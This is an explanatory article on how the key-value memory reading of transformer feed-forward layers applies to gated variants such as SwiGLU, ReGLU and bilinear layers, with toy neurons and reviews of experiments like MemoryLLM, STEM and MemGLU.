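# Key-value readings of gated and bilinear feed-forward layers

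## Feed-forward layers, key-value memories and gates

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, is a stack of two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in a text to another, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. One influential interpretation treats a feed-forward layer as a memory in which each hidden unit pairs a key, which detects some pattern in the input, with a value, a vector that the unit adds to the output when the pattern is present. Researchers developed this interpretation on layers in which each hidden unit compares the input with a single vector. Most language models now use gated layers, in which each hidden unit compares the input with two vectors and multiplies the results, and researchers have not agreed on what the key is in these layers.

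### The residual stream and the plain layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream, a notion that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a final matrix to get a score for each possible next token. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the parts of the model as reading from the stream and writing to it. A part reads by taking the dot product of the stream and a weight vector, which is large when the stream points in that vector's direction, and writes by adding a vector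 to the stream.

A plain feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function f between them. Let x be the residual stream at one position, after the normalisation that precedes the layer. Hidden unit i has an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ, and with bias terms left out the layer computes

FF(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₘ·x) vₘ

Each term involves only one hidden unit, so it makes sense to study the layer neuron by neuron, where a neuron is a hidden unit with its vectors. The number f(kᵢ·x) is the neuron's activation, and it sets how much of vᵢ the layer adds to the residual stream.

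Three choices of f matter here. ReLU is max(0, z), so it replaces every negative number with zero. GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Swish, also called SiLU, is z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. GELU and Swish are smooth approximations of ReLU, but they are negative for negative z. GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 and Swish a minimum of about −0.28.

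### The key-value reading

The standard statement of the memory reading comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They turned to feed-forward layers because these hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters (8d² per layer, against 4d² for attention, where d is the length of the residual stream vector) and had received much less study. Their formula is

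FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

K and V are matrices with one row per hidden unit. Row i of K is the key kᵢ, and row i of V is the value vᵢ. This is the same sum as above in matrix form. (Code for current models usually stores the values as the columns of a matrix called the down projection, but the vectors are the same.)

The name comes from a comparison with an earlier design, the neural memory, which computes softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V. Softmax turns the dot products into positive weights that sum to one, so a neural memory returns a weighted average of its values. The feed-forward layer differs only in replacing softmax with f, which does not normalise. Geva and colleagues call f(kᵢ·x) a memory coefficient and describe the coefficients as unnormalised and non-negative. They conjecture that each key captures a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that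 tend to follow that pattern.

Others had noticed the formal likeness before Geva and colleagues, who credit an observation from 2019. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the idea to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer. Geva and colleagues added a test of what the memories contain. They used a 16-layer ReLU model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia text. Graduate students examined 160 randomly sampled keys, looking for patterns in the 25 text prefixes with the highest coefficients for each, and found at least one pattern for every key.

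Each memory in this definition has a single key vector kᵢ, so it responds to inputs that point along kᵢ. With ReLU, the memory's coefficient is never negative, so the memory can contribute more or less of its value but never the opposite. This is nearly true for GELU and Swish. Neither property carries over to gated layers.

### Gated layers

The gated linear unit, or GLU, predates the key-value reading and was not designed as a memory. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* for a language model built from convolutions instead of attention. Their layer computes two projections of the same input, passes one through a sigmoid, and multiplies the two element by element. The sigmoid output lies between 0 and 1, so it controls how much of the other projection gets through, hence the word "gate". They argued that leaving the other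 projection linear helps training. An earlier design applied a tanh function there, which shrinks the gradient at every layer, whereas the linear branch lets the gradient pass without that shrinkage.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, moved the idea into the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. A neuron in the resulting layer has three vectors: a gate vector g, a linear vector u and an output vector v. It adds to the residual stream

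f(g·x) · (u·x) · v

Here g·x is the gate projection, which passes through the nonlinearity, and u·x is the linear projection, which does not. The neuron's activation is the product f(g·x)·(u·x), which multiplies its output vector. The layer's output is again a sum over neurons, each adding one vector scaled by its activation, so the output half of the key-value reading still applies. Only the input half changes, because the activation now depends on two projections of x.

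The members of the family differ only in f. The table gives Shazeer's results for each, with a plain ReLU layer as the baseline. The score is log-perplexity on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts missing tokens, so lower is better.

| Layer | Activation of one neuron | Log-perplexity, 65,536 steps | Log-perplexity, 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | max(0, k·x) | 1.997 | 1.677 |
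| GLU | σ(g·x) · (u·x) | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | (g·x) · (u·x) | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | max(0, g·x) · (u·x) | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(g·x) · (u·x) | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(g·x) · (u·x) | 1.942 | 1.633 |

A gated layer has three matrices where a plain one has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 in the gated models to keep the parameter count and the amount of computation the same. The models were encoder-decoder transformers with 12 layers on each side, and the task was to fill in deleted spans of web text.

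The multiplication seems to matter more than the choice of activation function. Plain layers with GELU or Swish ended at 1.679 and 1.683, no better than plain ReLU, while every gated variant beat all three. The bilinear layer, which has no activation function, still achieved about two-thirds of the best variant's improvement over ReLU. The gap of 0.003 between GEGLU and SwiGLU is too small to mean much, because each full-length result comes from one training run and repeated short runs of a single design varied by up to 0.010. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains and attributed them to "divine benevolence".

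Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, a survey of proposed changes to the transformer. Most of the changes did not help, but SwiGLU and GEGLU improved on ReLU in pre-training, fine-tuning and a separate translation task, without reducing speed. The check was not fully independent, since Shazeer was a co-author and the experiments used the same family of models and code.

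Most developers of open models adopted SwiGLU. Of the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined in 2025, those from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi families use SwiGLU, and the two Gemma-2 models use GEGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) lists SwiGLU for the dense Qwen3 models and a GELU gate for Gemma and for T5 v1.1, a Google encoder-decoder model. Many mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many separate feed-forward networks, also use SwiGLU.

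None of those families uses the bilinear form. It still matters to interpretability because its activations are simple enough to analyse from the weights alone, with tools such as eigenvectors. Bilinear layers also seem to perform only slightly worse than ReGLU and SwiGLU. In a six-layer model of roughly 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reports a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336 respectively.

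### A neuron with two inputs

To see how a gated neuron differs from one in a plain layer, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the gate vector is (1, 0), the linear vector is (0, 1), and f is Swish. The gate projection is then the first coordinate of the input, and the linear projection is the second.

| Input x | Gate projection | Swish of gate projection | Linear projection | Activation |
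|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 |
| (2, −3) | 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 |
| (−0.5, 3) | −0.5 | −0.19 | 3 | −0.57 |
| (−0.5, −3) | −0.5 | −0.19 | −3 | 0.57 |

A ReLU neuron could not produce −5.28 or −0.57 with any key, because ReLU has no negative outputs. A plain Swish neuron could not produce them either, because the minimum of Swish is about −0.28. The gated neuron's activation has no lower bound. When it is −5.28, the neuron subtracts 5.28 times its output vector from the residual stream.

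The four rows are the four possible sign combinations of the two projections. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for browsing the neurons of gated models, records example texts separately for each combination because the same neuron can behave quite differently in each. The activation alone does not identify the combination. In the toy neuron, the input (−0.5, −3) has an activation of 0.57 with both projections negative, and the input (0.5, 1.82) has the same activation with both positive. In a plain ReLU layer, by contrast, a positive activation always means that the input points to some degree along the key.

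How the neuron treats a negative gate projection depends on f, so an interpretation that suits one member of the family may not suit the others. With the same two vectors and the inputs in the same order, a bilinear neuron gives 6, −6, −1.5 and 1.5. A ReGLU neuron gives 6, −6, 0 and 0, because its gate is zero whenever the gate projection is negative. A sigmoid GLU neuron gives 2.64, −2.64, 1.13 and −1.13. Its gate is always positive, so the activation always has the same sign as the linear projection.

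### Which branch is the gate?

Authors disagree on which of the two branches to call the gate. Dauphin and colleagues use the name for the branch with the nonlinearity, as does the code for Meta's Llama models. In that code, the output of the matrix gate_proj passes through Swish, up_proj is the other input matrix, and down_proj holds the output vectors. Gerstner and Schütze write w_gate, w_in and w_out for the corresponding vectors of a single neuron. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) also call the Swish branch the gate in *MemoryLLM*, an Apple project that trains feed-forward layers directly on token embeddings so that each token has a fixed memory lookup. They call the vectors of the up projection the keys.

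Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, have it the other way round. They label the matrix inside Swish W_K, with K for key, and call the matrix of the linear branch "the gating matrix". So do Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, for whom the Swish branch measures the match with the key and the linear branch is a gating term that amplifies or suppresses the result. (To make matters worse, the matrix inside Swish is W_U in one of their equations and W_K in the next.)

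Inconsistent terminology can mislead anyone comparing the papers. Jaiswal and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both describe keys that match the input and a gate that strengthens or weakens the match, but what Jaiswal and colleagues call the key, Zhong and colleagues call the gate, and vice versa. The notation is also inconsistent. Dauphin and colleagues use W for the linear branch and V for the gate, while Shazeer uses W for the branch with the nonlinearity and V for the linear one.

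Sebastian Raschka, in an explainer on SwiGLU, points out that "gate" and "up" are only conventional names, which can be swapped without changing the operation. Swapping the vectors themselves does change it, except in a bilinear layer, where the product is the same in either order. If the toy neuron's gate and linear vectors trade places, its activation on (2, −3) goes from −5.28 to about −0.28, because Swish now shrinks the −3 to near zero. This difference between the two branches might bear on which of them should be called the key. Raschka also warns of an unrelated "gate" in mixture-of-experts models, the router that selects which expert networks receive a token.

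From here on, "gate projection" means the projection that passes through the nonlinearity, and "linear projection" means the other one, even where a paper under discussion uses different names. In a bilinear layer, neither branch has a nonlinearity, so the labels are arbitrary.

Fixing the names doesn't settle what the key is when a neuron has two reading vectors. In a plain layer, the key must be kᵢ because it is the only vector applied to the input. The toy neuron has two such vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its activation depends on both. Geva and colleagues' definition assigns a key to every value, but it was written for neurons with one reading vector.

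## The view that the gate is the key

A gated neuron looks most like a plain one if its gate vector g is treated as the key. The factor f(g·x) has the same form as the memory coefficient f(k·x) in Geva and colleagues' formula, and if the linear projection were fixed at 1, the gated neuron would be a plain one. On this view, each neuron still has a single key, and the linear projection adjusts what the layer retrieves. Ye and colleagues' notation reflects this view, although the activations they study are products of both branches.

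### SwiGLU as an associative memory

Zhong and colleagues work the view out mathematically. They start from a classical model, the associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors in a single matrix. To store a key k with a value v, one adds to the matrix the outer product vkᵀ, which contains every product of an entry of v with an entry of k. To retrieve with a query q, one multiplies the matrix by q, which gives

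(k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + … + (kₘ·q) vₘ

If q equals one of the stored keys, the output contains the matching value with a large weight. It also contains the other values, as noise, to the extent that their keys overlap with q. The noise disappears only if all the keys are orthogonal, and a space of d dimensions can hold only d such keys.

Replacing the dot product with another measure of similarity, which Zhong and colleagues call a kernel, can reduce the noise. They treat attention as an associative memory with an exponential kernel, and a plain ReLU layer as one with the kernel max(0, k·x), which drops every value whose key has a negative dot product with the input. For random keys and values, they estimate the ratio of noise power to signal power as N/d with plain dot products and N/(2d) with the ReLU kernel, where N is the number of stored pairs and d is the number of dimensions. A plain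 ReLU layer with four times as many neurons as dimensions would then have twice as much noise power as signal power. They hypothesize that feed-forward layers benefit from this imprecision because it lets them store several unrelated facts under similar keys.

They then rewrite SwiGLU in the same form. In the notation used here, the layer computes

(u₁·x) Swish(g₁·x) v₁ + … + (uₘ·x) Swish(gₘ·x) vₘ

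The Swish factor is the kernel, so g is the key, and u·x can "amplify or suppress" the response. This last step is a relabelling, and Zhong and colleagues do not test it on a trained model. They also do not explain why gating helps.

### Why the nonlinear branch?

One could equally well write the same formula with the labels exchanged, so the case for the gate depends on whether the two branches have different functions. In ReGLU they clearly do. When a ReGLU neuron's gate projection is negative, as it is for half of all input directions, the neuron contributes nothing, whatever its linear projection is. The linear projection makes the activation zero only when it is exactly zero itself, which almost never happens. If a key determines whether the layer retrieves a value at all, only the gate can be the key.

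This view also has some experimental support. *STEM* (2026) proposes enlarging transformers with lookup tables that store a separate set of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Replacing the linear projection with these stored numbers, one per neuron, improved performance on downstream tasks, but replacing the gate projection with them harmed it.

A lookup by token identity ignores the preceding text. Keys in Geva and colleagues' sense respond to that text, so the branch that needs context is the better candidate for the key. In the successful version, a neuron adds f(g·x)·c·v, where c is the number stored for the current token. The gate vector g is then the only vector the neuron compares with the input, so it is a key in nearly the original sense.

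*STEM* describes the result differently. In its account, the linear projection generates the "address" of the stored value and the gate adjusts it according to context. The experiment also used a modified architecture, and the branches may function differently in a standard SwiGLU model. Still, the experiment shows that the gate's access to context is harder to replace than the linear projection's.

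Engineers' terms often fit this view too. ONNX, a standard format for moving models between software frameworks, lists a gate and a "linear (value) input" as the two inputs in its *SwiGLU* specification. Taken literally, the second name puts the linear projection on the value side of the memory. The formula allows this, but the value is then no longer a fixed vector.

### What the key retrieves

The change is easiest to see in ReGLU. If a neuron with a positive gate projection is called open, the layer computes

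FF(x) = sum over open neurons of (gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) vᵢ

The product (uᵢ·x)vᵢ is the same vector as (vᵢuᵢᵀ)x, the result of multiplying the input by the matrix vᵢuᵢᵀ. The layer can therefore be written as

FF(x) = sum over open neurons of (gᵢ·x) · (vᵢuᵢᵀ)x

In a plain ReLU layer, the corresponding sum is over (kᵢ·x)·vᵢ, and a key that matches the input retrieves a vector. In ReGLU, a matching key retrieves a linear map, which the layer applies to the same input. The map has rank one, so all its outputs lie on the line through vᵢ and the origin. The input determines how far from zero the output lies and on which side.

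Suppose the toy neuron, with gate vector (1, 0) and linear vector (0, 1), has output vector (1, 2) and uses ReLU instead of Swish in its gate. The table compares it with a plain ReLU neuron that has key (1, 0) and value (1, 2).

| Input x | Match with the key | Plain neuron adds | Value in the ReGLU neuron, (u·x)v | ReGLU neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | (2, 4) | (3, 6) | (6, 12) |
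| (2, 0.5) | 2 | (2, 4) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (2, −3) | 2 | (2, 4) | (−3, −6) | (−6, −12) |
| (−2, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 6) | (0, 0) |

The first three inputs match the key equally well, so the plain neuron adds the same vector for each. The ReGLU neuron adds a different vector each time, because its value depends on the second coordinate, which does not affect the match with the key.

Imagine a neuron whose gate vector detects French text, whose linear vector gives a positive number for a plural subject and a negative one for a singular subject, and whose output vector raises the scores of plural verb endings. The neuron raises those scores on French text with a plural subject, lowers them on French text with a singular subject, and does nothing on English text. It stores something closer to a rule that French verb endings should match the subject in number than to a fixed prediction that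 plural endings come next. A plain neuron with the same gate and output vectors could only promote plural endings.

Geva and colleagues expected each value to contain a next-token distribution, which a researcher can look for by multiplying the value by the model's final matrix. The same calculation on a gated neuron's output vector still identifies the tokens whose scores the neuron affects, but it doesn't show whether the neuron raises or lowers them on a given input. That also depends on the linear vector, so a description of the value has to include something about the input.

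Another difficulty for the view that a gated neuron has only one key is that the matrix vᵢuᵢᵀ has exactly the form in which an associative memory stores a pair, with uᵢ as the key and vᵢ as the value. In Zhong and colleagues' own framework, the gate therefore retrieves a small memory that contains another key. The rewriting explains the gate's role, but the linear vector is still compared with the input, now as part of the value.

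### Negative multipliers and leaky gates

Zhong and colleagues' phrase "amplify or suppress" omits that the linear projection can also reverse the sign of a retrieved value. They compare the projection with the gates in some attention layers, which usually lie between 0 and 1 and are usually interpreted as a form of forgetting. A multiplier in that range can only weaken a retrieved value. The linear projection of a SwiGLU neuron can also be negative, which is why the toy neuron adds its output vector on (2, 3) and subtracts it on (2, −3), although both inputs match the gate vector equally well.

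This objection is serious if the value is the fixed vector v, since an equally good match with the key should not retrieve the opposite content. It mostly goes away if the value is the linear map, because any linear map gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs. Treating the value as a linear map therefore preserves the view but makes the value more complicated.

Extending Zhong and colleagues' noise calculation to gated layers leads to the same conclusion. They do not do this themselves, but the extension is simple if the linear vectors are also random and independent of the gate vectors. The best possible match is an input equal to a neuron's gate vector g. The multiplier is then u·g, which is as likely to be negative as positive and can be arbitrarily close to zero. When it is close to zero, the neuron returns almost no signal, and these cases make the expected ratio of noise to signal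 infinite. Trained vectors are not random, but for the neuron to retrieve v reliably when its key matches, training would have to align u at least roughly with g, so that a good match also gives a positive multiplier.

The other difficulty concerns closed gates. The argument that only the gate can switch a neuron off holds exactly for ReGLU but only approximately for SwiGLU. Zhong and colleagues do not analyse Swish separately because they consider it similar to ReLU. This simplification is reasonable for a plain layer, where the negative outputs of Swish stay small, but in a gated layer the linear projection multiplies them. For example, a gate projection of −1.28 and a linear projection of 10 give an activation of about −2.8, which is larger in size than the 1.5 produced by a gate projection of 1 and a linear projection of 2. Strongly negative gates do close the neuron for most purposes,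 since Swish(−10) is about −0.0005.

The view is least useful for bilinear layers, where neither branch can keep a neuron at zero over a whole region of inputs. Selection by the gate therefore cannot explain why the bilinear layer did better than plain ReLU in Shazeer's tests.

### Adding one to the linear projection

A recent variant of SwiGLU brings back part of the fixed value. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two mixture-of-experts models with openly available weights, notes that their SwiGLU is "unconventional, including clamping and a residual connection". The card does not explain the residual connection, but the code does. Oakland University's *GPT-OSS*, a lecture that goes through the implementation, shows that the layer adds 1 to the linear projection before multiplying the branches. Leaving out the clamping, which keeps extreme values within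 limits, each neuron adds

s(g·x) · (u·x + 1) · v

where s(z) = z·σ(1.702z), a version of Swish that closely approximates GELU. Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms:

s(g·x) · v + s(g·x) · (u·x) · v

The first is a neuron from a plain layer, with g as the key and v as a fixed value. The second is the usual gated neuron, with its input-dependent value. Without the offset, the toy neuron with this gate function would have an activation of 0 on the input (2, 0), because its linear projection is 0. With the offset, its activation is 1.94, so a match with the key retrieves v by default.

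The offset does not prevent sign reversal. On (2, −3), it changes the activation from −5.81 to −3.87, which is still negative. The code limits the linear projection to the range from −7 to 7, so the multiplier can range from −6 to 8, and it is negative whenever the linear projection is below −1.

The formula also does not imply that neurons in gpt-oss mostly retrieve fixed values. The code that Oakland University presents includes trainable biases in both projections, and a bias of −1 on the linear projection would cancel the added 1. Apart from a small effect on the clamping, the layer can compute the same functions with or without the added 1. It may still influence what the layer learns, since a neuron whose biases start near zero begins training with the fixed value in place. How much of the fixed value remains after training depends on the trained biases.

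In a company blog post, *What's actually different about GPT-OSS?*, Costello and Hsu (2025) explain the offset of 1 by saying that multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so a linear projection near zero leaves the gate's output almost unchanged. To see what offset a model would learn, they trained one with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 architecture on web text and made the offset a trainable number in each layer. In the first layer it fell to about 0.1, and they thought it might still be falling towards zero. It settled at around 0.55 in most layers and was slightly above 1 in the last.

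Most layers seem to have kept some of the fixed value when they had the option, while the first layer kept very little. This is weak evidence, because each offset is one number for the whole layer and reveals little about any individual neuron. The offset's importance also depends on how widely the linear projections vary, which the post does not report. It is also unclear whether the offset improves the model. OpenAI's constants did slightly worse than ordinary SwiGLU in Costello and Hsu's comparison. Their trained constants did better, reaching the same loss perhaps 20% sooner, but they had also trained the slope of the gate function and the clamping limits, so the gain may have nothing to do with the offset.

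The design has nevertheless spread beyond OpenAI. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, gives the same form for MiniMax M3, except that a constant β replaces the 1.

### Does a stronger match have to retrieve more?

If the gate projection measures how well the input matches a key, a better match should presumably retrieve more of the value. With ReLU and Swish it does, without any upper limit. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether a gated layer needs this property. They replaced Swish with a function borrowed from the physics of memristors, which are electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. They call the resulting layer MemGLU, and its gate is

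c₀ · tanh(z) · sech(z)

where sech(z) is 1/cosh(z) and c₀ is a constant that sets the scale. Before scaling, the function rises to a peak of 0.5 at z ≈ 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. It is about 0.26 at z = 2 and 0.01 at z = 5, so an input that matches the gate vector very strongly retrieves almost nothing.

For negative z the function is a mirror image with the sign reversed, so replacing x with −x changes the sign of both the gate's output and the linear projection. These changes cancel, and a MemGLU neuron therefore has the same activation on x and −x, as does a bilinear neuron. In both neurons, the gate vector behaves unlike a key in a ReLU layer, which responds to one direction and ignores the opposite one.

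Ge and colleagues trained pairs of small language models that differed only in the gate function, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. They trained three pairs at each of two model sizes and chose c₀ so that the two gates had outputs of similar magnitude at the start of training. Loss is negative log-likelihood on held-out text, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Training tokens | SwiGLU loss | MemGLU loss | Difference |
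|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 50 million | 5.727 | 5.720 | −0.11% |
| 30 million | 500 million | 3.554 | 3.558 | +0.12% |

MemGLU won all three comparisons at the smaller size and lost all three at the larger one. The smaller models were still poor predictors after so little training, with a perplexity of about 300, so the result for the larger models, at 30 million parameters, deserves more weight. MemGLU lost there by a very small but consistent margin, and two sizes are too few to tell whether the gap would widen in a model a thousand times larger. At least at these sizes, a gated layer can learn almost as well when its gate does not work as a match score.

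SwiGLU models may still use their gates as match scores. In the larger SwiGLU models, only 5.0% of gate projections were above 0.88, but these accounted for 55% of the total squared activation. In the MemGLU models, the figures were 4.0% and 8.6%. SwiGLU models of this size thus get most of their activation from a small number of strong matches, as one would expect of a memory, while MemGLU models spread it over weaker ones.

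Ge and colleagues also altered the gates of the trained SwiGLU models without retraining them. Setting the gate's output to zero wherever the gate projection exceeded 0.88 raised the loss of the larger models by 0.96. Capping the output at its value for a projection of 0.88 raised the loss by only 0.12. The exact numbers need some caution because these interventions put a model in states that did not occur in training, but the comparison suggests that these models depend heavily on which gates are strongly open and much less on how far they are open. This favours the gate as the branch that selects, although the MemGLU results show that a model trained with a different gate function need not use the gate in that way.

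## The view that the linear projection is the key

On the opposite view, the linear vector u is the key and the gate adjusts the match. Jaiswal and colleagues develop this view most fully for their MemoryLLM models, where each row of the up projection is a key, the corresponding vector in the down projection is its value, and the gate is a learned "reweighting function" that amplifies or suppresses each key's contribution. *STEM* gives nearly the same account, but it also calls the gate vectors "a second set of keys", which is closer to the view that both branches form one test.

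### The original gate

Treating the linear projection as the key suits the gated linear unit as Dauphin and colleagues designed it. The linear projection is a signal "modulated by the gates", and a sigmoid gate can only scale that signal down. If the linear projection u·x is 3, a gate projection of 4 gives an activation of 2.95 and a gate projection of −4 gives 0.05.

Jaiswal and colleagues do not cite this work, but they divide the labour in the same way. They apply the division to SwiGLU, where it fits less well. Since Swish(z) is z·σ(z), the activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

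σ(g·x) · (g·x) · (u·x)

The sigmoid now scales the product of both projections, and that product is the activation of a bilinear neuron. When u·x is 3, a gate projection of 4 gives 11.8 and a gate projection of −1 gives −0.81. The gate can therefore enlarge the match without limit or reverse its sign.

Reversal is a smaller problem for this view than for the view that the gate is the key. Here the gate multiplies the match, and because Swish never falls below about −0.28, a gate that reverses a match also shrinks it to at most 28% of its size. In the other view, the linear projection multiplies the match with the gate vector, and it can reverse that match without shrinking it, or even while enlarging it.

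The linear projection is an odd key, though, because it has no threshold. When the gate is open, an input that points away from u retrieves the negative of the value. The sign of the key is also arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a neuron's linear vector by a constant and dividing its output vector by the same constant leaves a SwiGLU layer unchanged. The constant can be −1, so the key u with the value v is the same neuron as the key −u with the value −v. If u seems to detect plural subjects, one could equally say that the neuron detects singular subjects and stores the opposite value. The sign of the gate vector is not arbitrary, because reversing it changes which inputs open the neuron.

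Even the original sigmoid gate can act as a key. Dauphin and colleagues write that gates let a model "select which words or features are relevant" to the next word. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) contains an extreme case, a sigmoid-gated neuron with weights set by hand for arithmetic. Its gate projection starts at −150 and adds 100 if the token is a number and another 100 if the neighbouring operator is a minus sign. The gate is therefore almost fully open for a number next to a minus sign and almost fully closed for a number next to a plus sign. The linear projection only copies the number's magnitude. All the testing takes place in the gate, so the linear vector is not a key in any useful sense. A hand-built neuron cannot show what training produces, but this one shows that the formula does not determine which projection is the key.

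A transformer also does not seem to need a sigmoid gate, which only scales its signal down. In Dauphin and colleagues' convolutional models, a bilinear layer reached a perplexity of 61 on a benchmark of news text, and the sigmoid gate lowered that by about 20 points. In Shazeer's transformers, however, the bilinear layer did slightly better than the sigmoid gate.

### A memory that sees only tokens

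Jaiswal and colleagues wanted a memory whose queries people can read. In an ordinary transformer, the input to a feed-forward layer mixes the current token with everything that attention and earlier layers have added, so it is hard to say in words what a key matches. Geva and colleagues needed human annotators to find the patterns. MemoryLLM avoids the problem by giving every feed-forward layer the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before any layer has processed it. If r is the residual stream and x₀ is the embedding, which each layer normalises separately, then

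new r = r + Attention(r) + FF(x₀)

Attention still takes the residual stream as input, but the outputs of the feed-forward layers don't depend on the context. Each feed-forward layer has exactly one output for each token in the vocabulary, so one can compute all the outputs after training and store them in a table. Jaiswal and colleagues trained models with about 250 million, 750 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of web text. For the largest model, which has 24 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the table takes up 12.6 GB.

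They describe retrieval in two steps. The layer first computes a coefficient for each key by taking the dot product of the key and the query, then reweights it with the gate:

c̃ᵢ = (uᵢ·x₀) · Swish(gᵢ·x₀)

It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its coefficient:

FF(x₀) = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

The second formula has c, the paper's symbol for the dot product before the gate acts on it, where one would expect c̃. This must be a slip, because without the gate the layer would be a single linear map, which contradicts the paper's definition. The slip does point to a weakness in the view, because without the gate almost every key would respond to every query.

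### What the clusters show

The missing tilde matters more in the paper's main interpretability result. For every token in the vocabulary, Jaiswal and colleagues took the vector of coefficients for the 5,464 neurons in the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter model. They grouped these vectors with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The clusters contained punctuation marks, personal names, places and tokens with shared linguistic properties. A measure of clustering stayed high in all 24 layers, dipping slightly in the middle layers. They conclude that tokens with similar meanings retrieve their outputs with similar keys.

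They call the clustered vectors c, without the tilde, but describe them as each key's contribution to the output, which fits the gated coefficients better. If the gate is included, each coefficient is the ordinary activation, the product of the two branches. Calling the gate the key would then change neither the coefficients nor the clusters, so the clusters are not evidence for either assignment.

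If the gate is not included, someone who takes the gate for the key would cluster the gate projections instead. The clusters would probably look much the same, because both projections are linear functions of the same embedding. Embeddings of related tokens usually already lie close together. A random matrix with 5,464 rows would preserve most distances between embeddings to within a few percent, apart from a common scale, so even untrained keys would produce meaningful clusters. Comparing the clusters with those of the raw embeddings, or of an untrained layer's coefficients, would show how much the keys contribute, but Jaiswal and colleagues report neither comparison.

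K-means also depends on the scale of each coefficient, which is arbitrary because of the symmetry in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Multiplying one neuron's linear vector by 100 and dividing its output vector by 100 would not change what the model computes, but that neuron would then dominate the distances between tokens. Multiplying each coefficient by the length of its output vector would fix this.

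### Layers without context

Even a clear result about MemoryLLM might not apply to ordinary models. In MemoryLLM, the word "bank" produces the same gate values in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. If the gate in an ordinary layer serves to respond to context, MemoryLLM's gate lacks that function and may therefore look like mere reweighting.

The lookup experiment in *STEM* suggests that the gate has that job, but the differences were small. In models with 350 million parameters, average accuracy over eight tasks was 49.72% for the ordinary model, 50.90% with the linear projection replaced in a third of the layers, and 49.10% with the gate projection replaced. Replacing the gate projection gave better results than replacing the linear projection on three of the eight tasks.

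Removing context also worsens the model's predictions. After training on 50 billion tokens, a MemoryLLM model with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, against 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. The work also seems to be spread differently across the layers. In an ordinary model, removing a feed-forward layer does the most damage near the beginning and the end, while in MemoryLLM only the first few layers matter much.

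### Recall and reasoning

Because MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers work separately from attention, Jaiswal and colleagues could scale down their output and see which abilities suffered. They multiplied the output of every feed-forward layer in the 1-billion-parameter model by a factor between 1 and 0.5. The table compares the results at 1 and 0.5. Scores are accuracies, except for Wikitext-2, which uses perplexity (lower is better).

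| Task | Jaiswal and colleagues' category | Full strength | Half strength | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-2 | Recall | 24.3 | 53.7 | +121% |
| LAMBADA | Recall | 36.1% | 10.9% | −70% |
| SiQA | Recall | 78.3% | 53.8% | −31% |
| ARC-Easy | Recall | 51.6% | 31.7% | −39% |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 37.2% | 33.0% | −11% |
| Winogrande | Reasoning | 52.3% | 50.1% | −4% |
| BoolQ | Reasoning | 62.1% | 61.3% | −1% |
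| PIQA | Reasoning | 70.2% | 68.0% | −3% |

They take this to mean that feed-forward memory matters more for recall than for reasoning. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because two of the reasoning scores had almost no room to fall. Winogrande questions have two options, so guessing gives 50%, and a model that always answers "yes" gets about 62% on BoolQ. The categories are also debatable. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and its designers chose passages where readers need the earlier sentences to guess it.

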